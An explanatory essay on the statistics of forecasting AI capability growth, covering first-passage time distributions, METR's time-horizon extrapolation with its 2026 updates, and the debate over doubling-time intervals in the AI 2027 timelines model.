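Louis Bachelier derived this distribution in 1900 for the time a stock takes to reach a given price. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) uses it for particles drifting towards a receiver. The distribution also appears in a dispute about the doubling times in *AI 2027*.

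The mean of the distribution is D/g, the same as without noise. At the moment of arrival, the logarithm has risen by exactly D. Its expected rise is g times the expected wait, since the shocks average zero, so the expected wait must be D/g. Noise therefore leaves the mean date unchanged if the drift is fixed. (If measurements come only once a year, capability may already be past the target when the crossing shows up, which makes the measured mean slightly later.)

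The median wait is shorter than the mean because bad luck can delay arrival by many years, while good luck can only bring it forward to today. For a target ten doublings away, with a drift of two doublings a year and noise of two doublings per square-root year (a standard deviation of two doublings after one year and four after four years), the mean wait is 5 years and the median is about 4.55. After exactly five years, there is a 50% chance that capability is above the target, but a 59% chance that it has reached the target at some point.

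In this sense, more variance makes the forecast slightly earlier. For a distant target, the gap between the mean and the median is roughly σ²/(2g²) years, and it does not grow with the distance. With Farmer and Lafond's data, independent shocks would give a gap of about six weeks for transistors and a little over a year for solar modules. Correlation between neighbouring years would roughly double both gaps. The standard deviation of the arrival time grows with the square root of the distance, so for distant targets it is small compared with the wait.

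Parameter uncertainty has a much larger effect. Suppose the forecaster in the ten-doubling example estimated the drift of two doublings a year from only five years of data. The standard error is then 2/√5, or about 0.9 doublings a year. If the forecaster treats the true drift as normally distributed around the estimate, the 80% interval for the arrival time widens from 2.6–7.9 years to 2.4–12.2 years. The median stays at about 4.55 years, much as uncertainty about a constant growth rate does not change the median date when the median rate is fixed. The mean becomes infinite because the drift now has a 1.3% chance of being zero or negative.

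### Average growth in level

These results apply when the forecaster holds fixed the average growth of the logarithm of capability. They change if the forecaster instead holds fixed the growth of average capability. For example, a technology that doubles in one year and halves in the next has yearly changes of +100% and −50%, which average +25%, yet it ends where it started. The average change in its logarithm is zero, which correctly reflects its lack of net progress towards a target.

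In the random walk, average capability grows at a rate of g + σ²/2, with both g and σ in natural-log units. In the ten-doubling example, this rate is about 3.4 doublings a year, compared with a drift of two. Average capability therefore reaches the target after slightly less than three years, but the median wait is 4.55 years.

If a forecaster instead fixes the growth of average capability at two doublings a year and adds the same noise, the drift must fall to about 0.6 doublings a year to keep that average unchanged. The mean wait then rises from 5 years to 16.3, and the median to about 12.4. If the noise rises to about 2.4 doublings per square-root year, the drift is zero. Capability is still certain to reach the target eventually, but the mean wait is infinite. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) also notes this property of the zero-drift case. A forecaster who averages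 yearly percentage increases and treats the result as the drift will therefore expect the target too soon. Fitting a line to the logarithms of capability avoids this mistake.

The average forecast cost falls more slowly than the median because the average is dominated by cases in which slow progress leaves costs high. With parameter uncertainty, the average eventually rises without limit, which is one reason Farmer and Lafond forecast the median. Under their figures for solar modules, the average price would stop falling after about 60 years, at roughly 9% of today's price. It would therefore never reach a target of 5% of today's price, although the median would reach that target in 30 years.

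### One doubling time or a new one for each doubling

Many forecasters simulate possible futures by drawing random doubling times rather than yearly shocks. They must either draw one doubling time and use it all the way to the target, which represents parameter uncertainty, or draw a new one for every doubling, which represents noise.

Suppose the doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Its median is 4.7 months, its mean is 5.4 months, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.5. The table gives the time needed for ten doublings. In the middle row, half the variance in the logarithm of the doubling time is common to all ten doublings, and half is independent from one doubling to the next.

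| How the forecaster draws the doubling times | Median (months) | Mean (months) | 80% interval (months) | Chance of arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for all ten doublings | 47 | 54 | 25 to 90 | 29% |
| Half the variance shared | 50 | 54 | 31 to 81 | 19% |
| A new draw for each doubling | 53 | 54 | 43 to 66 | 1% |

The mean is the same in every row because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are related. With one shared draw, the total is ten times a single doubling time, so its median is ten times 4.7 months. With independent draws, the total is ten times the average of ten different doubling times. Long doubling times lie further above the median than short ones lie below it, so the average of several draws tends to exceed the median of one. As the number of doublings grows, that average settles near the mean of 5.4 months,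 and the median total approaches the mean total.

The medians differ by only six months, but the chances of early arrival differ much more. If all ten doublings share one draw, the target is reached within three years whenever that doubling time is below 3.6 months, whereas ten independent draws would have to average less than 3.6 months, which is very unlikely.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, a good year tended to be followed by another good year, so the shocks were not fully independent, but in their model this correlation lasts only one year. Uncertainty about the drift lasts for the whole forecast. An expert who gives a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time usually means that the trend itself could be anywhere in that range. Drawing a new doubling time at every step would turn most of that uncertainty into noise that cancels out, making the range of forecast dates far too narrow.

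## METR's extrapolation to one-month tasks

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the time-horizon trend to estimate, with error bars, the date it would reach one-month tasks. The forecast is easy to reproduce and can now be compared with more than a year of later data.

### From a fitted line to a date

The target was a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, about the number of hours a person works in a month. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outdo most knowledgeable people given a month could also write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job needs.

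METR fitted the trend line by ordinary least squares to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 (with a horizon of two seconds) to OpenAI's o3 (110 minutes). The line has a doubling time of 207 days and reaches 167 hours, or one month of work, in mid-2029. Because o3 was well above the trend, starting from its own horizon with the same doubling time would give an earlier date, December 2028.

METR estimated the error bars by randomly varying the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculating the date each time. For three sources, it resampled the tasks, the models or the repeated attempts at each task. For another, it multiplied every human completion time by a random factor, with a spread taken from the recorded times. It also varied technical choices, such as how much weight to give groups of similar tasks. The resulting 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's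 introduction puts the late end at mid-2031. The interval is this narrow because the analysis gives little probability to doubling times much longer than eight months. The trend for 2024 and 2025 alone gives much earlier dates, with half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but it is based on only seven models.

Kwa and colleagues warned that the error bars don't account for future changes in the trend or for whether the results apply to real work. They attributed most of their uncertainty to these two omissions. The interval therefore shows how precisely the data determine the trend line, assuming the trend continues. Readers often missed this distinction, and one of the paper's main authors later complained in METR's note on the method's limits that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

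In one of the paper's three checks on how the results carry over to real work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software, and the AI systems' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the target is a month of a maintainer's work, it is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings beyond 167 hours of contractor work. At 207 days per doubling, that adds 1.3 to 2.4 years, more than the distance from the middle of the published interval to either end.

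METR also scored tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or irreversible mistakes. Its longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points for tasks of the same length, but AI improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. If that is also true of much messier work, messiness moves the forecast date later by a fixed number of doubling times without changing the growth rate.

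The remaining check used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. It gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take people. This would make older models look too weak and growth look too fast, so even the growth rate can depend on who estimates the human times.

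A one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive between 1.1 and 1.4 years later than one at 50%, because horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter but have almost the same doubling time.

### Solving a fitted line for a date

A fitted line gives the date as a ratio of two estimates. Let x̄ be the average release date of the models and ȳ the average logarithm of their horizons. A least-squares line always passes through this middle point, so its equation is

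y = ȳ + g(x − x̄),

where g is the fitted growth rate. If y* is the logarithm of the target, the line reaches it at

x* = x̄ + (y* − ȳ)/g.

An error in the slope pivots the fitted line about the middle of the data. If the slope is too steep, the line is also too high at the latest release date, and both errors make the forecast date too early. A simulation that takes the current level and the growth rate from the same line but draws them independently ignores this correlation, which makes the range of dates too narrow. For example, suppose the middle of the data is two years before the latest model and the target is four years after it. An error in the slope then accumulates over six years. Independent draws treat the error accumulated over the first two years as unrelated to the error accumulated over the last four, so the combined error is equivalent to only √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, years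 of accumulation.

If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be higher, which would move the whole trend line up but leave its slope much the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope more than any particular model's horizon.

The slope is in the denominator, so a symmetric error in it gives a lopsided range of dates. The usual way to find the range is Fieller's theorem, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller. For each possible date, it asks whether the height of the line on that date is statistically compatible with the target, and it keeps every date that passes. Let D = y* − ȳ be the distance to the target from the middle of the data, and d the time in years from the middle of the data to the date being tested. If u is the standard error of ȳ and v that of the slope, the 95% interval contains every d for which

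(D − gd)² ≤ c²(u² + v²d²),

where c is the cut-off from Student's t distribution. If ȳ is known exactly, the interval simply runs from D/(g + cv) to D/(g − cv), which are the dates implied by the fastest and slowest slopes in the slope's own 95% interval.

Suppose a forecaster has data on seven AI models, released two months apart, whose horizons scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The line rises three doublings a year, and the target is six doublings above the middle of the data. The best estimate of the target date is 24 months after the middle of the data, and Fieller's interval runs from 16 to 47 months. The common shortcut, adding and subtracting a margin of error, gives 12 to 36 months, which is too early at both ends.

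If the scatter were slightly more than one doubling, cv would exceed g and the interval would have no latest date. The data would then be compatible with no growth, in which case AI would never reach the target. The shortcut would still give a finite range. The missing latest date is related to the infinite mean dates that arise when the growth rate might be close to zero, but a confidence interval for the date can have an end even when the mean is infinite, as long as the interval for the slope excludes zero.

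The series from 2019 avoids this problem because its slope, 1.76 doublings a year, has a 95% interval of 1.52 to 2.20, which is far from zero. The interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, even extends slightly further below the estimate of 207 days than above it. The problem can arise when the slope is fitted to a short window of recent data. If models appear at regular intervals, the standard error of the slope is proportional to the length of the window raised to the power −1.5, so halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8.

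### The forecast with 2026 data

Time horizons soon rose far above the 2025 line. In its note on limits, METR reports that they grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, whereas a doubling time of 207 days would have given 2.5-fold growth. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. The model's interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

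A one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. METR's revised estimates, published in January 2026, give three doubling times, depending on which years of data the fit includes. The table shows how many days it would take to reach one month at each rate, starting from 16 hours and from both ends of the interval for Mythos Preview.

| Data used | Doubling time (days) | Wait from 8.5 hours | Wait from 16 hours | Wait from 55 hours |
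|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 844 | 665 | 315 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 562 | 443 | 210 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 381 | 300 | 142 |

Counting from May 2026, the dates in the 16-hour column are March 2028, July 2027 and March 2027. All three are earlier than mid-2028, the start of the 80% interval from 2025. The first row's date is earlier mostly because the starting point is higher, since its doubling time is close to the original 207 days. The 2025 line gives a horizon of only about three and a half hours for May 2026, compared with the 16 hours used here.

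The forecast wait ranges from 300 to 665 days depending on the data window, a spread of 365 days. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives waits of 362 to 545 days, a spread of 183 days. The choice of window therefore changes the forecast about twice as much as the sampling error within one window, so reporting only the sampling error would leave out the larger part of the uncertainty about the growth rate.

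Uncertainty about the current level is now about as important as the choice of window. If the doubling time since 2023 holds, the interval for Mythos Preview gives waits from 210 to 562 days, a range of 352 days. In 2025, when more than seven doublings remained, the doubling time mattered much more than the level.

A forecaster who cannot decide between the three windows could give each a probability of one third. If the current time horizon is known to be 16 hours, the median wait is then 443 days and the mean is 469. The wait at the mean of the three growth rates is 423 days, which is 46 days shorter than the mean wait. The target is only 3.4 doublings away. For one ten doublings away, the difference would be about 140 days.

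### Which years of data to use

If the growth rate has been constant since 2019, the longest series gives the best estimate, and the faster recent rates are partly due to chance. If growth sped up in 2023 or 2024, the older data don't reflect the current rate.

The evidence that the growth rate has changed has become stronger. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the growth rate since 2023 within 11% of the rate since 2019. In a later version, Kwa and colleagues estimated that growth since 2023 was about 20% faster, and noted that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In METR's January 2026 table, growth since 2023 is 50% faster than growth since 2019.

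Some of that increase comes from a change in the tasks. METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The revision lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The two fits used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different range of difficulty, with a different underlying trend. For a target 3.4 doublings away, the change from 165 to 131 days brings the forecast date forward by almost four months.

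One problem with the fit since 2019 is that it combines old and new horizons, because METR did not test the models from before 2023 on the new tasks. The resulting doubling time of 196.5 days is almost the same as before, but the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well.

Forecasters also tend to choose a starting year after seeing the data. A forecaster who notices a fast stretch and fits a line to it will, on average, overestimate the future rate, because the stretch stood out partly by luck. METR's table gives no error interval for the rate since 2024, where this risk is greatest. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal test for a change in slope. They also suggested that faster growth might not last because developers had begun to train models specifically to carry out long series of actions, which might be a one-time gain.

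Analysts also got different recent rates from METR's results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published in August, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded progress was perhaps 50% faster than in the past. Five months later, METR's doubling time for 2024 and 2025 together was well below both of his yearly estimates. Two strong models from November 2025 and the new tasks explain at least part of the difference.

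Growth may also have changed after most of these data were collected, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be an example. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company's index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The index covers one company and does not measure time horizons. But if growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor relative to the rate since 2023, the 443-day wait would shrink to 233 days. Resampling the data from before October 2025 could not have revealed such a change, so Kwa and colleagues excluded it from their error bars.

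### Measuring the horizon near the limit of the tasks

The best models now succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on a few long tasks and on the method of analysis. No task in the January set takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

In a research note, METR (2026) examined how much this affects the results, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. The choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

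The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. In one of the note's tests, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve gave horizons up to 35% lower for recent models. At the doubling time since 2023, a 35% reduction would delay a one-month horizon by about 81 days.

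Errors in the human times probably raise the longest horizons as well. The note reports that 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. Many of the highest estimates are therefore probably too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the note does not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

In March 2026, METR also found and corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. For a forecast that starts from the latest model, a 20% cut delays the target by about six weeks at 131 days per doubling. The effect on the slope is smaller: if the correction had grown steadily from zero at the start of 2024 to 20% two years later, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 92.

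Most of these adjustments lower the newest horizons, so they suggest a later date than the 16-hour column does. They still do not support the 2025 forecast, because even a 7-hour horizon in February 2026 was more than twice what the original line gives for that month.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models were weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The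 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI's weakness at judgement might only keep its performance on real work a fixed number of doublings behind the benchmark. But Naam reports that, from June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A few months at one company is weak evidence, but if the difference in growth rates lasts, the delay will increase with every doubling.

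### Whether every doubling is an equal step

A constant-rate forecast treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, and made the chance of success depend on the gap between the two. They then estimated how difficulty rises with human time by fitting one flexible curve for all the AIs. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

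Their models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

As a result, a steady rise in AI's ability would not produce a constant doubling time. The time horizon would double faster between 2 and 30 minutes, a range of almost four doublings, than before or after. Extending the trend from this range would forecast later targets too early, even if the horizon was measured correctly. Frontier models crossed the range mostly in 2023 and 2024, when the two shorter data windows begin.

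METR's published trend mostly avoids this error because its method assumes a straight-line relation, which makes each model's estimated horizon depend on its results across all the tasks, not only those near the 50% point. The estimates therefore follow Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They say that METR's chart shows a steady rise in ability, but that METR converts ability into minutes and hours using a relation that is wrong in the flat stretch.

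Forecasting one-month tasks requires the same conversion at lengths where the January set had no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off or rise steeply beyond 30 hours, and that the existing data can't show which. About 2.5 of the 3.4 doublings from 16 to 167 hours are beyond 30 hours. If each of those 2.5 takes twice the doubling time since 2023, the wait rises from 443 days to 767. If each takes half the doubling time, the wait falls to 281 days. A forecaster who considers half, the same and double equally likely still has a median of 443 days, but a mean of 497.

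## The AI 2027 forecast: wide intervals for the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues took the error bars on their one-month forecast from METR's data. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the same trend, but its ranges come mostly from its authors' judgement. It estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

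### Two methods

The first method extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for the required horizon is ten working years, because he expects real work to be much harder than METR's tasks. Jurkovic's is about a month and a half. These targets are roughly 16 and 10 doublings away. At a steady 4.7 months per doubling, AI would reach them in 2031 and 2029, but both forecasters' median date with this method is 2027. That date is earlier mainly because the model also allows for shrinking doubling times and for AI that speeds up research.

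Lifland puts more weight on the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, which means roughly matching what the best human could score in eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that level and a superhuman coder. These include reaching a longer time horizon, working in large codebases, working without automatic feedback, and becoming faster and cheaper. The model measures each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, adds them up, and shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research.

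Both methods simulate thousands of futures, drawing most inputs from lognormal distributions. The forecasters give an 80% interval for each of these inputs, and the simulation fits a lognormal to the interval's two ends. The forecasters don't set the median separately, because the fit makes it the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product).

In April 2025 the second method gave Lifland a median of December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2032. An update in May moved Lifland's median to March 2030, mainly by allowing for diminishing returns to research. None of the update's listed changes altered the intervals for the doubling time. One added uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from better software, which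 moved the medians two to three months later, although the simulations were precise only to within a month or two.

### From 2.5–9 months to 0.5–18 months

The first method's 80% interval for the doubling time is 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic based it on three of METR's estimates: seven months since 2019, three and a half since the start of 2024, and two and a half on SWE-bench Verified. They trusted the longer series more but noted that the recent trends were faster. The fitted lognormal has a median of 4.7 months, a mean of 5.4 months and a log-spread of 0.50.

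The second method uses the doubling time at the later point when AI has saturated RE-Bench, measured on a hypothetical set of tasks that begins with RE-Bench alone. The interval for this doubling time is 0.5 to 18 months. The fitted lognormal has a median of 3.0 months, a mean of 8.0 months and a log-spread of 1.40, so its median is shorter than that of the first distribution but its mean is longer. Its density peaks at about 13 days.

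The two forecasters gave three reasons for the change. Growth might have sped up by then or, less probably, slowed. The new starting tasks added uncertainty. They also thought AI would pass the milestone in other respects before METR's trend reached the required horizon, so the doubling time towards the milestone itself should be shorter. They combined these adjustments by intuition. They therefore lowered the median partly on purpose, but their explanation doesn't show how much of the drop they intended.

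titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to the first reason. The simulation draws from the faster distribution in every future, including those in which the doubling time is supposed to be constant. Those futures therefore speed up before saturation and then stop speeding up.

### Johnson's objection

Peter Johnson, whose criticisms had prompted the May update, argued in comments on the forum LessWrong that the lognormal distributions greatly exaggerate the chance of very short doubling times. He preferred the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a noisy trend takes to first reach a target, and compared the two distributions at the same mean and variance.

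Lifland replied that he had trouble interpreting Johnson's plot. He had asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to make the same comparison, and the two curves looked very similar. He was right about the first interval, for which the matched inverse Gaussian has the same median (4.7 months) and 10th percentile (2.5 months) as the lognormal.

Johnson's plot looked different because its curves had different variances. Under the formula in his link, the lognormal has a variance of about 34.5 and the inverse Gaussian has a variance of about 2.6. He seems to have entered the variance in place of the shape parameter, which is large when the distribution is narrow. The plotted lognormal gives a 16% chance of a doubling time under one month, while the plotted inverse Gaussian gives about five in a million. A correctly matched inverse Gaussian gives 18%.

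Johnson then revised his argument and explained to another reader that it applied only to the second interval. The matched inverse Gaussian for that interval has a mean of 7.97 months and a shape parameter of 1.315. Johnson cited a mathematical paper on doubling processes for the rule that the mean divided by the shape parameter should be far below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The ratio is 6.1 for the second interval and 0.28 for the first. He concluded that in the second case the uncertainty no longer represented a lack of knowledge and had become the main cause of the short timelines. He compared this to increasing the noise in a stock market model and then being surprised that some companies are expected to soar.

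A result from finance shows what the ratio measures. Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017), in *Returns and Doubling Times*, proved that if an investment's returns are normally distributed with mean g and variance σ², its doubling time has an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean ln 2/g and shape parameter (ln 2)²/σ². Dividing one by the other gives

mean / shape = σ² / (g · ln 2).

Johnson's limit of 2/ln 2 is therefore reached when σ²/2 equals g. Average capability grows at g + σ²/2, so above this limit noise adds more to average growth than the underlying trend does. For a lognormal matched on mean and variance, the ratio of variance to squared mean is exp(s²) − 1, which exceeds the limit when the log-spread s is above about 1.16.

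Lifland and Jurkovic used the second interval for parameter uncertainty, so each simulated future gets a single draw, which governs all its doublings. Someone who knows little about the growth rate could reasonably have a range this wide. Johnson's ratio shows that the range is too wide for the noise in one doubling. If the interval described noise, the time horizon would have an underlying growth rate of 1.5 doublings a year and noise with a standard deviation of three doublings after one year. It would then have a 31% chance of being lower a year later, although the best existing model does not get worse.

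Noise would also partly cancel over several doublings. If each doubling time is an independent draw from an inverse Gaussian distribution, then by a scaling rule from Buchen and colleagues, the total time for five doublings has five times the mean and 25 times the shape parameter of a single doubling time. The median total is about 25 months, compared with about ten months if a single draw is used for all five doublings.

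### Testing the objection

The table uses the time-horizon gap in the second method to compare five distributions for the doubling time, in months. Lifland's medians put the 80% horizon at about 2.7 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench and the required horizon at about 89 hours, five doublings apart. The last column assumes that one doubling time applies to all five doublings and ignores any later speed-up.

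| Distribution | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Chance that five doublings take under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interval, lognormal | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 9% |
| Second interval, lognormal | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18 | 44% |
| Inverse Gaussian with the second interval's mean and variance | 0.4 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 19 | 54% |
| Lognormal with the second interval's mean, log-spread cut to 0.50 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 13 | 2% |
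| Lognormal with the second interval's median, log-spread cut to 0.50 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 33% |

Replacing the lognormal with an inverse Gaussian, with no other change, makes the forecast earlier. The median falls from 3.0 months to 2.1, and the chance of closing the gap within a year rises. Johnson's first comment was correct about the most extreme values, since the lognormal gives a doubling time below three days a chance of about 0.75%, about twenty times the inverse Gaussian's figure. But doubling times that short are too rare to affect the median much.

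The other two changes reduce the uncertainty. If the mean stays at 8.0 months, the median doubling time rises from 3.0 months to 7.0, and the median wait for five doublings rises from 15 months to 35. Johnson described this change using a narrower inverse Gaussian and said it would make the superhuman coder arrive much later, but he did not recommend it as the solution. If the median doubling time stays at 3.0 months instead, the median wait stays at 15 months, but the 10th percentile of the wait rises from about two and a half months to eight. Johnson later wrote that he would trust the model more with a change like this, which makes the fastest cases less likely and keeps the median roughly the same. He had been surprised by how much probability the forecast gave to a superhuman coder already existing or being about to arrive.

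His objection is therefore strongest for very early dates. The 10th percentile of the doubling time fell by a factor of five between the first interval and the second. The lower median contributed a factor of 1.6 and the greater log-spread a factor of 3.2. The two changes have about the same effect on the chance of arrival within a year. The first interval gives a 9% chance, which would rise to 31% if only the spread increased and to 33% if only the median fell.

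Elsewhere in the discussion, Lifland argued that a longer doubling time would not change the second method's results much, because most of the time in that method comes from other gaps. His published estimates support the point about the other gaps, since the medians of those six add up to 24.5 months, compared with a median of 18 for the time-horizon gap. But the effect would still be substantial, because holding the mean doubling time fixed would add about 20 months to the median for the time-horizon gap, measured at the 2024 pace.

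### How asking for an interval moves the median

If a forecaster decides that the first interval, 2.5 to 9 months, is too narrow and extends it by a month and a half at each end, the new interval is 1 to 10.5 months. This lowers the lognormal median from 4.7 months to 3.2 and the mean from 5.4 to 4.9. The forecaster may not notice the change, because the midpoint is still 5.75. The median falls because the lower end has been divided by 2.5, while the upper end has been multiplied by only 1.17. To widen the interval without changing the median, the forecaster would have to divide the lower end and multiply the upper end by the same number. A factor of two, for example, gives 1.25 to 18 months.

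The second interval in the forecast has the same upper end, but its lower end is 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic doubled the first interval's upper end and divided its lower end by five, so the median fell by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6.

The gap for cost and speed is a clearer case. Lifland's reasoning led him to a range of 0.2 to 3 years, which he then widened "for good measure" to 0.1 to 4 years. This added a year at the slow end and took only about five weeks off the fast end, but the lognormal median fell from 9.3 months to 7.6 because halving the lower end outweighed raising the upper end by a third. The mean rose from about 16 months to 21. The published interval, 1 to 48 months, rounds the lower end down from 1.2 months, which lowers the median further, to 6.9 months. Lifland later found a separate mistake in his reasoning about this gap.

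Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic needed to favour early dates for this to happen. A positive quantity is bounded below by zero but has no upper bound, so lowering the bottom of its interval slightly can change that end by a large ratio. Asking forecasters for the median as well as the two ends would expose the problem. If a forecaster gave ends of 0.5 and 18 months and a median of 4.7, no lognormal would fit all three numbers, and the simulation would need another distribution.

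Forecasters who think in growth rates would widen the range in yet another way, by keeping the mean growth rate at the first distribution's 2.9 doublings a year. Raising that distribution's log-spread to 1.40 would then make the median doubling time 11 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second, wider interval raises the mean doubling time, but it also raises the mean growth rate from 2.9 to 10.6 doublings a year. It can therefore look pessimistic to someone who averages doubling times and very optimistic to someone who averages growth rates.

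### The case for a wide interval

If forecasters should report how unsure they are of the growth rate, a narrower interval would be less honest, even if it produced more believable dates. The second interval describes growth at an unknown future date on tasks that nobody has assembled, and METR's own estimates in 2025 already differed by almost a factor of three. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland had told critics on LessWrong that publishing such estimates at least lets others examine the reasoning.

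Narrowing the range around a mean of 8.0 months would have been a strong claim. It would have left only a 4% chance that the doubling time is 2.9 months or less, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for the trend since 2024. METR's doubling times for all three data windows fall within the first interval, 2.5 to 9 months. They aren't a direct test of the second interval, which concerns a different set of tasks.

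Still, a forecaster can want a wide interval without accepting everything the lognormal implies. The second distribution gives about a 3% chance that the time horizon doubles every week or faster, which would take AI from tasks of under three hours to tasks of more than two working weeks in five weeks or less. A forecaster who finds 3% far too high could keep a wide interval and choose a distribution with less probability at the fast extreme. The slow extreme needs the same check, since the lognormal gives less than a 2% chance to a doubling time of more than five years and none at all to growth that stops. These checks could make the median earlier or later, depending on how the forecaster moves the probability.

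### Adding up uncertain gaps

The second method's medians are also hard to infer from its inputs. titotal mostly tested the model by setting each input to its median, but warned that this is only an approximation, because the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians.

Lifland's two largest gaps after the time horizon are working without automatic feedback and becoming fast and cheap enough. The first has a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. The second has a median of 6.9 months and an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. The medians add up to about 13 months, but if the gaps are independent, the median total is about 19 months. It is higher because closing one gap quickly can't make up for a delay of several years in the other.

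The size of the effect depends on how strongly the gaps are correlated. If they always moved together, both would be at their medians in the same future, and the median total would be 13 months, the sum of the two medians. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, because whatever makes one capability hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. Under that assumption, the median total for these two gaps is about 15 months. The mean total is 42 months regardless of the correlation.

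*Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, an essay by the FutureSearch forecasters, praises the method for breaking the problem into categories that people can forecast separately and then sum. Gaps forecast separately can still be correlated, and the choice of correlation visibly changes the forecast date. A stronger correlation makes the median date earlier but very long totals more likely.

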